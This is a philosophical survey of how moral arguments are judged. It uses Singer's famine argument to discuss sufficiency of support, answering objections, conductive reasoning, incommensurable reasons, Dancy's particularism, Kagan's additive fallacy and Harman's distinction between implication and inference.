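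That is probably the strongest reason for judging arguments one at a time. If the student forgets line 3, a utilitarian and a libertarian can both mark her down without consulting the rest of their beliefs. Hoffmann and Catrambone claim only to identify objectively bad arguments, and leave open whether anyone can identify good ones in the same way. Critics also attacked Stern for treating climate policy as a matter of costs and benefits when it might be a matter of not harming the innocent, and for the rate at which he discounted the future. Reasonable people can disagree about both, so Hoffmann and Catrambone would leave those disputes to debate rather than to a grader.

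### Blair's second thoughts

In 1991, Blair concluded that there is no general answer to how much support is enough when the premises don't entail the conclusion and nothing obvious is missing. He rejected the demand for validity. He also rejected the idea that support is sufficient whenever the parties to a discussion freely agree that it is, because people can agree to accept a plainly inadequate argument. He proposed that we apply the standards of the intellectual community whose subject the argument belongs to. Survey researchers, for instance, now design questionnaires more rigorously than they did some decades ago, and an argument from survey data has to meet the newer standard.

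An obvious difficulty is that astrologers are a community with standards too. Blair answered that a community must be able to defend its standards by argument, and that "there must be standards of sufficiency for arguments about standards of sufficiency". Hitchcock thinks this works as long as those further standards are common to different communities. Blair's answer is less helpful for arguments about famine relief, because moral philosophers have no agreed counterpart to the rules of questionnaire design, and most people who argue about what they owe to refugees are not moral philosophers.

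By 2007 Blair had become more cautious. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* he held that the criteria keep a place in the evaluation of arguments, "but in much-modified roles". Hitchcock explains that, for arguments meant to justify a claim, sufficiency is "a placeholder for whatever version and standards of sufficiency are appropriate" to the situation. Acceptability is largely a placeholder too. Blair also explained that by a good argument he and Johnson had meant one worth taking seriously, which ought to prompt people to consider changing their minds. This modest aim makes the view easier to defend. A grader can think that Singer's argument should make readers reconsider without thinking that it settles what they should do.

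Hitchcock goes further and calls the requirement of local sufficiency a "somewhat empty truism". He says the main task is to specify what counts as enough for a given type of argument, used for a given purpose, with given consequences. Courts do this when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime, but only a balance of probabilities in a civil case, where less depends on the verdict.

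Setting a standard of support for Singer's argument by analogy with the courts requires first comparing the importance of clothes and lives, and that comparison is a large part of what he is arguing for. A reader who wrongly accepts his conclusion gives up some clothes she was entitled to buy, whereas one who wrongly rejects it lets people die whom she ought to have saved. If the second error is much worse, the analogy implies that the argument needs rather little support.

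Without a general threshold for sufficient support, any particular requirement, such as three good reasons rather than two or five, looks arbitrary. One alternative is to ask whether the arguer has dealt with the case against the conclusion. Blair moved toward this approach. He came to think that sufficiency has to cover replies to objections, so an evaluator usually assesses the whole case for a claim rather than one inference. In 2013 he held that nobody has sufficient support for a conclusion while a good argument against it remains unrefuted.

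He later decided that he had gone too far. When people deliberate about what to do, there are often good reasons on both sides, and each side may have argued successfully that its reasons are good. A committee can agree, on sufficient grounds, that saving millions is a good reason to adopt a policy before it decides whether to adopt it. Similarly, a grader could find that Singer gives sufficient support to the claim that preventing starvation is a strong reason to give, and suspend judgment on whether people ought to give, all things considered.

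### The duty to answer objections

Johnson made replying to objections part of his definition of an argument. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000) he distinguished an argument's illative core, meaning its premises, conclusion and the inference between them, from its dialectical tier, in which the arguer deals with objections, rival positions and the consequences of her own position. He reasoned that people argue to persuade others rationally. Arguing for a conclusion would be pointless if nobody doubted it, and those who doubt it usually have some reason that the arguer can't just ignore. He later softened the definition and held only that a paradigm case of argument has a dialectical tier.

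Govier thought he had noticed something important and supported him with research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of school failure, repeat offending and unemployment. Between 30 and 40 per cent couldn't describe a view different from their own, and half couldn't produce an objection to their own view. One said that opponents "would have every argument in the book" but still wouldn't be persuasive. The interviews were about causes, not morals. They mainly give teachers a reason to make students practise answering objections, and they don't show that an argument supports its conclusion any less when it leaves objections out.

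The tier also creates a regress. Singer anticipates the objection that famine relief is the government's job and replies to it. His reply is another argument, so someone may object to it, and he would then owe another reply. Govier also pointed out that a person might answer every known objection on 30 November and meet a new one on 1 December. If an argument must answer every objection to be complete, nobody has ever given a complete argument.

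Govier's solution is to distinguish an Exhaustive Case from a Good Case, both relative to a time. Someone with an Exhaustive Case has a cogent main argument and has dealt cogently with every objection and rival position raised so far. Someone with a Good Case also has a cogent main argument, but has dealt only with the significant objections and rival positions. An objection can be significant because it would, if it held, refute the position or show that the argument is worthless, or because the audience takes it seriously. Govier thinks an arguer should answer even an objection she considers silly if the audience finds it important. Dealing with an objection can also mean accepting it and changing one's position.

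By this standard, Singer may well have had a Good Case in 1972 and needed to add to it once Arthur raised his objection. Govier accepted that arguing can go on forever and thought this was realistic, since few questions worth arguing about are ever finally settled. She was franker than most about the remaining difficulty of saying which objections count as significant. Her answer refers to an audience, so a grader who has only the text must first decide whom the text is for.

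A case with replies to three or four objections gives a grader more to judge than five numbered lines, but far less than a moral outlook would. The grader can read Singer's whole paper in an hour and assess his replies without knowing what he thinks about punishment or promising.

Some considerations count against a conclusion without being objections to the argument for it. According to Paglieri's *Critical Review of Conductive Argument* (2013), Johnson warned against confusing the two. Suppose a woman who gives to famine relief will have less to spend on her children's birthdays. Because this is true and counts against giving, she has to weigh it rather than rebut it.

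### Wellman's challenge and response

Carl Wellman, an American moral philosopher, thought that much moral reasoning consists of this kind of weighing. In *Challenge and Response: Justification in Ethics* (1971), he argued that logicians were wrong to divide all arguments into deductive and inductive. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* describes the further category he proposed, conductive arguments, in which the arguer supports a conclusion by citing distinct considerations, each relevant by itself. On Wellman's definition, the premises and conclusion are about the same individual case, the premises support the conclusion without entailing it, and the arguer doesn't appeal to other cases.

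He distinguished three kinds of conductive argument by the reasons they include. The first gives a single reason for its conclusion, as when someone argues that you ought to help a man because he has been very kind to you. The second gives several reasons for its conclusion, and the third gives reasons both for and against it. ICAR's *Conductive Argument* gives one of his examples of the third kind: a parent ought to take a son to a film that suits children and won't be showing tomorrow, even though the lawn needs cutting.

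In conductive form, the famine argument might run: these people are starving, this fund can reach them, and you would hardly miss the money, so although you had been looking forward to a new coat, you ought to give. This version omits Singer's premise 2, so nobody has to defend a principle about everything people ought to prevent, and someone who thinks that principle false can still find the argument persuasive. The argument also doesn't depend equally on every premise. The student's numbered version fails without line 3, but the conductive version is only weakened if you would miss the money, because the starvation still counts in favour of giving.

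The grader now has to assess whether the reasons for giving outweigh the reasons against. Hans Hansen, another informal logician, proposed that every such argument contains an unstated "on-balance premise" that they do. Derek Allen shows in *Justification in Ethics* that this premise may need defending too, using a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A surgeon could save five patients by cutting up Chuck, a healthy man who has come in for tests, and using his organs. Most people are sure that the surgeon mustn't, and may find it self-evident that the wrong to Chuck outweighs the five deaths. A utilitarian will disagree, since five deaths are worse than one. Allen offers the reply that morality forbids harming an innocent person even for the best overall result, which is a general principle that applies beyond Chuck's case.

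So some conductive arguments lead back to general principles when people press them, but many don't, because nobody seriously disputes the weighing. For example, people can see that the lawn can wait until Sunday without a theory of parental duty. Hitchcock argues in *Appeals to considerations* (2013) that weighing is only one way of judging whether the conclusion of such an argument follows, and that sometimes the considerations settle the matter conclusively.

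Wellman's account of justification explains why people may stop giving reasons where they do. He modelled justification on an exchange between someone who makes a claim and someone who challenges it. A claim counts as justified until someone actually challenges it, and a person then justifies it by meeting the challenges made. She has no obligation to give another reason merely because someone might ask for one.

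This view also deals with the regress of reasons. A woman tells her brother that he ought to give to the relief fund. He asks why, and she answers that people are starving. He says he has heard the money never arrives. This is a real challenge, so she shows him a report of last month's deliveries. He has no further doubts, and she has justified her claim without tracing it to a self-evident foundation or fitting it into a system of her other moral beliefs. She has relied on some things that neither of them questioned, such as that starvation is bad. If he sincerely questioned that, she would owe him an answer, but a person sincerely questions only so many things, so the regress ends.

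If claims are justified until someone challenges them, as Wellman's model holds, then the claim that a cruel practice is permissible seems to be justified in a community where everybody approves of it. A defender of Wellman can reply that this justification is provisional, that outsiders may challenge the practice, and that its victims almost certainly already have. This reply helps, but justification still depends on whose challenges get made. Daniels had the same worry when he noted that considered judgments may reflect only a person's class or culture. A grader is in a slightly better position than the community because she can raise the missing challenge herself.

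### Good arguments as routes to justified belief

On Wellman's model, an arguer's task depends on what other people doubt. Harvey Siegel, Christoph Lumer and James Freeman tie the quality of an argument more closely to whether its conclusion deserves belief. Lumer says the standard output of an argument in this epistemological approach is knowledge or justified belief, and he counts Johnson's "rational persuasion" as a similar goal.

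Siegel takes an argument in the basic sense to be a sequence of propositions, some of which give reasons for another. Its quality depends on whether the reasons support the thesis, not on whether they convinced anyone or whether the people discussing them followed good rules of debate. Lumer (2023), in *Justifying the Epistemological Theory of Argumentation*, agrees with most of this but thinks Siegel separates arguments too sharply from persuasion. For Lumer, a good argument sets out conditions under which its thesis is acceptable. A reader who checks that they hold comes to see for herself that the thesis is acceptable. On this account, the argument about the Curies is bad because no one could use it to find out anything.

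Lumer separates two assessments that graders tend to merge. The first is of the argument itself: whether its premises are true, its conclusion follows, it avoids circularity, and people can follow its steps. The second is whether the argument is adequate for persuading a particular person at a particular time, which requires that the person already recognise the premises as true or be able to do so on the spot. Singer's argument is the same for every reader, but one who has never heard of the relief fund can't yet use it to reach a justified belief, while one who has seen the fund's accounts perhaps can.

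This weakens Ivanova and Gubelmann's point that a sticker marked "organic" is reason enough for one shopper and not for another. Lumer could reply that the argument depends on the assumption that the stickers are generally reliable, and that the suspicious shopper lacks access to this assumption. Once someone states it as a premise, the shoppers disagree about that premise and not about how well the premises support the conclusion. It is unclear whether everything in a reader's background can be stated as a premise.

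Freeman describes the same process as a transfer of justification. A premise is acceptable if someone would be justified in believing it, and premises are adequate grounds if they pass that justification on to the conclusion. Every argument that isn't circular eventually reaches premises for which the arguer gives no argument. Freeman compares these with the basic beliefs of foundationalism, but doesn't think they must be certain. If they had to be, hardly any argument about public affairs would have acceptable premises. He prefers a view derived from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. On this view, a person may take a belief as basic if she can presume that the faculties that produced it are generally reliable and working normally. Courts presume this of eyewitnesses' sight and hearing, so a lawyer couldn't discredit testimony just by pointing out that it relies on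 them.

Intuitionists think that at least some moral claims need no support from other beliefs. Russ Shafer-Landau, whose views Allen sets out, calls a proposition self-evident if adequately understanding it and attending to it is enough to justify believing it. His example is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to take pleasure in another's pain. He says that nobody can prove that this claim is self-evident, but he denies that this is a problem, because a person can be justified in a belief without being able to show others that it is justified.

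A sadist might fully understand the proposition and still not believe it. Shafer-Landau attributes this to the sadist's other attitudes. Allen suspects that the same kind of explanation applies to the rest of us, who perhaps find the proposition evident only because we already disapprove of sadistic pleasure. If Allen is right, moral premises are less independent of a person's outlook than the intuitionist says.

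Even so, Singer's line 1, that suffering and death from hunger are very bad, is a good candidate for self-evidence, and on the intuitionist's view a reader may rely on it without first checking how it fits with her other views. But Shafer-Landau denies that verdicts about what someone ought to do, all things considered, are ever self-evident. He also denies that people infer them from moral principles, and holds that they are justified if a reliable way of forming moral beliefs produced them. On his theory, then, reflection alone can entitle a reader to some of Singer's premises, but an argument from moral principles would not by itself justify her in concluding that she ought to give.

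### What people do with single arguments

People often learn from single arguments. Someone reads Singer and realises that she has always assumed she owes less to strangers far away, and that she can't say why. She may go on to find a reason, or she may give up the assumption. Either way, she has learned something about her own beliefs from one paper, without first deciding whether she was a utilitarian. A holist will rightly point out that the argument affected her only because of other things she believed, but she didn't have to survey those beliefs to learn from it.

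She couldn't have consulted a finished moral system, because nobody has one. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach a wide equilibrium, and Daniels's background theories have no obvious limit. If a moral belief were justified only as part of a completed system, no one would yet be justified in believing that the passer-by should pull the child out of the pond. Hoffmann and Catrambone also note that graders don't have time to settle an argument's quality by deliberation, and neither do people checking their own reasoning in a hurry.

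Elgin's holism already allows arguments to be judged one at a time to some extent, since she grants existing convictions a little credibility before anyone has examined the whole system they belong to. A holist like Elgin could let a grader mark Singer's argument by itself, provided the grader would change the mark if a good enough objection came up. Some rhetoricians, notably Christian Kock, would still not allow this, because they doubt that any argument about what to do could earn the mark "sufficient".

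## The view that no general standard of sufficiency fits moral argument

Johnson, Blair and Govier disagreed about how much support is enough, but they all thought the question made sense. The Danish rhetorician Christian Kock (2007), in *Norms of Legitimate Dissensus*, argued that the question makes no sense for arguments about what to do. The philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Shelly Kagan argue that the same consideration may count for more in one case than in another, which is a different reason for doubt.

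### Choice, and reasons without a common scale

Kock starts from Aristotle's remark that "choice is not true or false". In his view, two people discussing what to do can reason well, keep to the rules and still disagree, without either having made a mistake. He calls this legitimate dissensus. He thinks most theorists of argument have instead treated discussion as a kind of chess, in which both players accept the rules and so agree at the end about who has won.

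To explain it he turned to Rawls, who had asked in 1989 why sincere reasoning leads to agreement in natural science, at least in the long run, but so often fails to in politics. Rawls set aside stupidity and self-interest, and listed some sources of disagreement that would remain among reasonable people. He later called them the burdens of judgment:

- The evidence may be conflicting and complex.
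- People who agree about which considerations are relevant may disagree about their weight.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
- People's experience of life affects how they assess evidence and weigh values, and their experiences differ.
- There are often different kinds of normative considerations on both sides, which makes an overall assessment difficult.
- People have to choose among values they cherish, and may find no clear answer about which comes first.

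Rawls thought that only the last two are peculiar to reasoning about values, and these two matter most to Kock. Kock argues that reasons of different kinds have no common scale. A business can subtract its costs from its returns because both are sums of money, but a government considering war to bring democracy to another country has to compare deaths with a benefit of a quite different kind.

He takes his definition of incommensurable reasons from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Two competing reasons are incommensurable if neither defeats the other and they aren't equally strong. (If they were equal, any small extra advantage on one side would settle the matter.) When reasons are incommensurable, it is reasonable to act on either. Raz thinks that such conflicts are common, and that reasons typically make an option eligible without requiring anyone to choose it.

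Kock's own example is a couple, Dick and Jane, who are thinking of buying a large Chesterfield armchair. They agree that it is comfortable but ugly. Dick cares more about the comfort and wants to buy it, while Jane can't stand the look of it. Neither has overlooked a fact, and the chair will still be both comfortable and ugly whatever they decide. In a dispute about what is true, by contrast, the evidence for the losing side loses its importance once people know the answer. Jane can therefore accept everything Dick says in the chair's favour without being bound to agree to buy it.

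He concludes from this that validity, inference and sufficiency "all have to go" as standards for arguments about action. He doesn't accept that sufficiency is a more modest standard than validity. He says the word has a clear meaning only if sufficient premises yield an inference, as in mathematics, and that inference is "the negation of choice".

### The norms Kock proposes instead

Kock still thinks people can argue about action well or badly. His norms require debaters to give reasons on every point in dispute, including reasons for rejecting anything the other side has said. They mustn't use wording that assumes a contested claim. They should acknowledge the other side's good reasons and then explain why their own matter more. So Jane should acknowledge that the chair is comfortable and try to make the couple's teenage children see its ugliness as she does, since their votes may settle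 the matter.

Kock illustrated a breach of these norms with a Danish law on marriages between Danes and foreigners. Such couples could live in Denmark only if both partners were at least 24 and met several other conditions. Supporters said the law would prevent forced marriages, and opponents said it curtailed personal freedom. According to Kock, the opponents rarely addressed the point about forced marriages. Under his norms, this is a fault even if the opponents were right about the law. He hoped for a "meta-consensus", a term he borrowed from the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, in which each side recognises the other's values as legitimate and they disagree only about which should have priority.

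A grader who applied these norms to Singer would probably give him about the same marks as for global sufficiency, low for the numbered argument and higher for the full paper. But Kock asks the arguer to compare opposing considerations, whereas many theorists would ask her to rebut them.

### Whether enough support has to mean entailment

Blair's test counts support as sufficient if it would be unreasonable to grant the premises and still reject the conclusion. This gives "sufficient" a fairly clear meaning without requiring entailment. The jurors who convict the van bomber have sufficient evidence in this sense.

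The jurors are deciding a question of fact, but Kock (2007) denies that defeasible support works for questions of action. *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* criticises Douglas Walton's model, in which an argument for an action shifts the burden of proof to the opponent. The opponent must then either accept the conclusion for the time being or raise a critical question, such as whether there are other goals to consider. Kock points out that there are always other goals. Nearly every policy, for example, costs money that people could spend on something else. If raising the question of other goals is enough to defeat an argument, then it defeats every argument for doing anything, and excellent arguments fare no better than absurd ones.

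That is a good objection to Walton's model as Kock describes it, but it doesn't apply to every account of defeasible support. On Ross's account, a more urgent duty can outweigh a promise without anyone finding fault with the promise, which remains a real reason. We can then ask whether all the reasons together, including those against, are sufficient for a conclusion about what to do.

Kock (2003), in *Multidimensionality and Non-Deductiveness in Deliberative Argumentation*, had already argued against this move using two American court cases. An 85-year-old man had stopped eating after a stroke, and a judge refused to let his nursing home force-feed him. Another judge refused to let a 26-year-old woman with severe cerebral palsy die in the same way. A newspaper columnist, Ellen Goodman, agreed with both rulings. Kock says she was consistent, because the patient's wish was a legitimate reason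 in both cases but was outweighed in one of them. Someone might add the patients' ages and illnesses to the premises and claim that each full set entails the ruling. Kock replies that this would require a weight for every factor and a threshold for how much weight is enough, and that any such threshold would be arbitrary.

He is probably right about the threshold, but there can be clear cases on either side of an arbitrary line. No exact number of years makes someone old, but a man of 85 is clearly old. Rawls says that vague concepts leave a range within which reasonable people may differ, which suggests that some cases fall outside that range.

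Kock argues that because there "may be no objective" way to tell which side outweighs the other, no argument for or against an action is ever sufficient. The premise is plausible, but it leaves room for many arguments about action that are clearly sufficient and many that clearly aren't. Singer's argument for rescuing a child from a pond is surely sufficient. Muddy clothes and a child's death differ in kind at least as much as comfort and elegance do, yet no reasonable person would weigh them up and leave the child to drown. On Raz's definition, two reasons are incommensurate only if neither defeats the other, so a difference in kind is not enough to make them incommensurate.

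### Whether moral questions are choices

The armchair is also an odd model for moral questions, because the family does nothing wrong by buying the chair the children like, whereas the passer-by wrongs the child by keeping his clothes dry. Dancy discusses a similar contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, where he says that moral reasons bear on moral choices and that nothing like them normally bears on choosing between a rum truffle and a peppermint cream.

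According to Kock, people engaged in practical reasoning argue for proposals, such as a president's proposal to invade Iraq, and a proposal can't be true or false. He says explicitly that a proposal isn't a claim about what anyone *ought* to do, though such claims may serve as premises. But Singer's conclusion is a claim about what affluent people ought to do. On Kock's own classification, then, it isn't a proposal, and the point that proposals are neither true nor false doesn't apply to it. A reader could find the premises sufficient for line 5 and still have to decide whether to act on it.

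Incommensurability is more of a problem, because it could affect claims about what people ought to do as well as their decisions. Suppose a woman can either give her savings to the relief fund or spend them on care that would let her mother stay at home. If Raz is right, these reasons may be incommensurate, which would make either choice reasonable. In that case, an argument that she *ought* to give the money to the fund is insufficient, but an argument that she *may* give it could be sufficient. So a grader who accepts incommensurability has a reason to check how strong the conclusion is, but no reason to stop asking whether the premises are enough for it.

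### Dancy's holism about reasons

In both of Kock's court cases, the patient's wish counts in favour of the same thing, though it is outweighed in one of them. Dancy's holism about reasons allows more variation than this, since it holds that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason at all in another, or a reason against it.

His simplest example concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you are on a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The appearance then gives no support at all to "red", rather than weak support that other reasons outweigh.

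Promises can work in a similar way. Suppose you have promised a friend the money you might otherwise give to the relief fund. The promise counts in favour of paying your friend. Now suppose your friend got the promise out of you by threats. Dancy would say that the promise then gives you no reason to pay, so there is nothing for the starving refugees' need to outweigh. He calls the absence of threats an *enabling condition*. It isn't a reason to pay your friend, but the promise wouldn't be a reason without it.

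Dancy's opponents can reply that the real reason was always that you promised and nobody threatened you. They will soon have to add that you didn't promise to do something immoral, and then deal with further exceptions. Even if they eventually reach a formula without exceptions, Dancy says, they will only have a guarantee that it contains a reason somewhere, and that reason is still that you promised.

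If Dancy is right, "you promised, so you ought to pay" may be sufficient in one case but not in another, even though the wording is identical and the premise is true in both. A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), traces this to a more general disagreement. Many philosophers assume that if some facts fully account for another fact, that fact must hold wherever they do. Dancy denies this, holding that even a complete list of what makes one act wrong could also be true of another act that isn't wrong.

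Dancy also doubts that an evaluator will find much inference to assess. When someone says "that is stealing, and therefore you shouldn't do it", he thinks they are pointing out what makes the act wrong, not deducing its wrongness from a principle about stealing.

A grader can still judge whether support is sufficient. The threats undercut the support from the promise, just as news that the lorries couldn't reach the refugees undercut the short famine argument. If she knows the circumstances, she can say that the promise was reason enough to pay. But she can't carry her verdict over to the next argument with the same premise. Dancy allows her to learn from earlier cases if she takes them to show what *may* matter in the new one and then checks whether it does.

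### Kagan's additive fallacy

Many philosophers apply their verdict on one case to others, often by comparing two cases that differ in a single respect. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded from this that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

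*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* sets another pair of cases against this one. In the first, you are driving two injured people to hospital when you see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If you stop to save him, the other two will die, so you drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder doesn't, although in both cases one person dies and two live. By Rachels's method, this pair would show that killing *is* worse than letting die.

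Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized the method of comparing cases that differ in only one factor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels has to assume that if a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every such pair. Kagan thought this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is a sum, to which each factor contributes separately. He asked why the factors should be added and not, say, multiplied. A factor that doubles whatever is already there turns 10 into 20 but leaves 0 at 0, so it could matter a great deal in one pair of cases and not at all in another.

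The two pairs don't prove that the force of a factor varies. Perhaps killing is worse by the same amount in both pairs, and people fail to notice this in the bathroom case because both men are so appalling. Richard Trammell, whom the survey of the doctrine quotes, compared this to mixing green persimmon juice into two wines. If you can't tell them apart afterwards, that doesn't show they are the same wine. But this explanation doesn't help Rachels, because it means that people can compare a pair of cases and miss a real difference between them.

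Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that whether values add up has no real significance for abstract things such as propositions, where one might suspect that people can always assign values to the parts that give the right total. But Rachels also needs the difference between killing and letting die to count for the same in his bathroom example as it does in a hospital.

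An argument by analogy may be weaker than it looks. Suppose someone argues that distance makes no moral difference to whether you should save a drowning child, so it makes none to famine relief. Even if the premise is true, distance might matter when a million people could help and it is unclear who should. The arguer needs a reason to think the two cases don't differ in a way that affects the moral importance of distance.

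### Reasons with a constant force

Garrett Cullity accepts part of this view. In his contribution to Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), he defends a "weak particularism" on which some considerations change their force and others don't. The fact that you would enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but not if you would be enjoying someone's humiliation. However, the fact that an act would make others suffer for your enjoyment always counts against it. Cullity imagines an evil megalomaniac whom somebody has to hurt to save the world. He says you may hurt the megalomaniac for that reason, but that hurting him for fun would still be wrong.

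This seems right, and Dancy could accept it, since he allows that there may be some invariant reasons and denies only that morality depends on having a good supply of them. Cullity's example also shows how narrow such reasons tend to be. Its description includes the bad motive, as do his other examples, such as stealing for enjoyment. A grader could give a premise like this the same force wherever it appeared, but most of the premises she sees will be broader, such as that someone needs help, that an act would be a lie, or that somebody promised.

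Cullity's account of these broader premises may be more useful to a grader. He argues that people explain things against a background of what is normal. If the trees beside a vineyard usually flower before the grapes ripen but one year don't, that may explain why the birds ate the grapes. If the trees never flower early, nobody would mention them. Similarly, when you go to the pub because you would enjoy it, your reason is the enjoyment, and you needn't add that going is harmless. So when an argument's only premise is that you promised, a grader can reasonably assume that nobody threatened you, and give the promise its usual force until she learns otherwise.

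### Holism about reasons and holism about justification

Dancy's holism has little to do with holism about justification, the view of Rawls and Daniels that a moral belief is justified as part of a whole set of beliefs. A foundationalist could accept his view and reject theirs. She might believe that the force of a promise varies, that she can simply see in each case whether a promise counts, and that these judgments need no support from her other beliefs.

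A utilitarian could hold the opposite combination. He thinks that suffering always counts against an act, and that equal amounts of it count equally. He may justify this principle by saying that it fits his considered judgments and background theories better than any rival does. He would then hold that the force of suffering never varies, but that his belief about its force is justified only by how well it fits with his other beliefs.

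The two views also differ on what a grader should examine. To find out whether "you promised" is reason enough, a grader following Dancy would look at how you came to promise and what you promised to do, while one following Rawls and Daniels would consider what else she believes about promises, and why.

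## Whether the support from one argument can be separated from the rest of a view

Someone who thinks an argument is valid can still disbelieve its conclusion, provided she rejects at least one premise. An informal logician will say that she has settled whether the premises support the conclusion and now has to assess the premises themselves. A holist will reply that whether she should accept the premises depends partly on how strongly she disbelieves the conclusion, and on much else that she believes.

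### One argument, opposite reactions

Singer hoped that anyone who accepted his assumptions would accept his conclusion, and some readers did. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay inspired Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to found the organisation, and 11,083 people have taken its pledge to give 10 per cent of their income. Many of them could probably give more without losing anything of moral significance, so the pledge may fall short of what Singer asks.

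According to Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, most philosophers rejected the conclusion of Singer's argument. Timmerman calls the argument valid and says that finding its conclusion absurd doesn't refute it, so critics have to say which premise they reject and why. He rejects Singer's 2009 version of the principle, which says that it is wrong not to prevent something bad if you can do so without sacrificing anything "nearly as important".

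Timmerman asks us to imagine Lisa, who is on her way to her bank. Hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she gets there. She passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child whom she could pull out in about five minutes. Once she enters the bank, the children still in the water will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Singer's principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children each day until she has little more than she needs to stay healthy. Timmerman thinks that she is morally permitted to stop early at least once in eighty years to go to the theatre, which would make the principle false.

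Timmerman is still rejecting a principle because of what it implies, but he has a better argument than someone who simply dislikes Singer's conclusion. He also explains why the original pond example misled people. Readers imagine the rescue as a single event, so their judgment about it doesn't commit them to making the same sacrifice every day. This weakens the pond example's support for the principle, even for a reader who has no opinion about Lisa's case.

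The case is a weaker objection to the moderate principle in line 2 of the numbered argument. A defender could say that a life without any theatre lacks something morally significant, so line 2 permits Lisa to go occasionally. But then affluent people may also keep some money for the theatre, and Singer's conclusion covers less of their spending.

In place of Singer's principle, Miller (2004), in *Beneficence, duty and distance*, proposed that our concern for people in need should be so strong that any greater concern would risk making our own lives worse, but that it needn't be stronger. This permits some luxuries, and Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, objects that it permits too many. A rich woman whose great ambition is to visit every capital city could spend a fortune on travel and give nothing, because giving up the ambition would make her life worse. Slater is sure that she ought to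 give, so he rejects Miller's principle as too lenient, much as Miller rejected Singer's as too strict.

It is hard to find a principle that demands neither too little nor too much. Noggle, following James Fishkin, argues in *Give Till It Hurts?* that any principle strong enough to require one cheap rescue becomes overwhelming when a person applies it to each of the millions who need help.

Rawls set aside judgments by people who stand to gain from them. Affluent readers stand to gain if Singer is wrong, so by that standard, many of those who feel that he asks too much are making a suspect judgment rather than a considered one. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, also distrusts the intuitions that Miller relies on. He thinks that reflective equilibrium can support a moderate principle, but that such a principle may still demand a great deal of well-off people in a world with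 so much need.

### Harman on implication and inference

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman based his book *Change in View* (1986) on the distinction between implication and inference. Implication is a relation between propositions, in which some follow from others. Inference, which he also called reasoning, is something a person does when she changes her beliefs. This distinction explains why readers can agree about Singer's logic and disagree about what to believe. Ordinary language blurs it because, as Harman (2011) points out in *Moral Reasoning*, "reasoning" and "argument" can each mean an activity or an abstract structure.

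If *p* is true, and *q* is true if *p* is, then *q* is true without exception. Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that no exceptionless rule of inference corresponds to this rule of implication. Someone who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" may find *q* absurd in the light of her other beliefs, and then she should give up one of the two instead of accepting *q*. Or *q* may be so trivial that she has no reason to infer it. Harman also thought that someone who notices that her beliefs are inconsistent, but doesn't know how best to repair them, should sometimes live with the inconsistency for a while, as most people sensibly do with paradoxes. A reader of Singer who finds lines 1 to 4 plausible and line 5 incredible could reasonably do the same.

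On Harman's account, people decide what to infer by looking for the best overall view. They try to make their beliefs explain more and fit together better, and they avoid changing them without a positive reason. These aims can conflict, and a person can't balance them by looking only at the numbered lines of a single argument.

Probabilities show how far the implication constrains a reader. If she is 90 per cent confident of each of Singer's four premises and the argument is valid, she should be at least 60 per cent confident of line 5, because her doubt about the conclusion shouldn't exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. If she is only 10 per cent confident of line 5, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 90 percentage points. In that case, if she has doubts of 5 points each about lines 1, 3 and 4, she can be at most 25 per cent confident of Singer's principle.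 These limits are the same for everybody, but they don't determine whether she should become more confident of the conclusion or less confident of the principle. Harman thought that people can reason with probabilities only in very special cases, so the figures are best taken as an illustration.

A grader can therefore judge whether line 5 of an argument follows from lines 1 to 4 by thinking carefully about those five lines alone. But to say whether a particular reader should come to believe line 5, she would need to know what else that reader believes, and how firmly.

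People can dispute even whether an argument's premises imply its conclusion. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, argues that Singer's published arguments for a duty to donate are invalid because people can prevent suffering without donating money, for example by volunteering or campaigning for better policies. The numbered argument avoids this objection only because line 4 says that giving those sums is affluent people's means of helping. Luczak would presumably reject line 4. Anyone can check whether his objection holds against a given wording by reading it closely, but close reading can't show whether Lisa may go to the theatre.

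Tanaka argues against Harman's distinction, which he describes as the orthodox position among philosophers and logicians. His argument starts from paraconsistent logic, which denies that a contradiction implies everything. Even if he is right about how logic bears on reasoning, that doesn't show that whether line 5 follows from lines 1 to 4 depends on the reader.

The distinction helps less with the short famine argument, because its premises support the conclusion only defeasibly, if at all. Asking how much they support it seems more like asking what to infer.

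### Hypotheses tested in groups

The holist's case resembles one that the French physicist Pierre Duhem made about physics in 1906. He argued that a physicist can't test a hypothesis by itself, because it yields a prediction only together with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but the physicist can't tell which from the failure alone.

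Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the positions of the known planets. They kept the law, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they looked for another unseen planet, but there was none. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravitation. The astronomers were therefore right to keep Newton's law when Uranus strayed, but explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing it.

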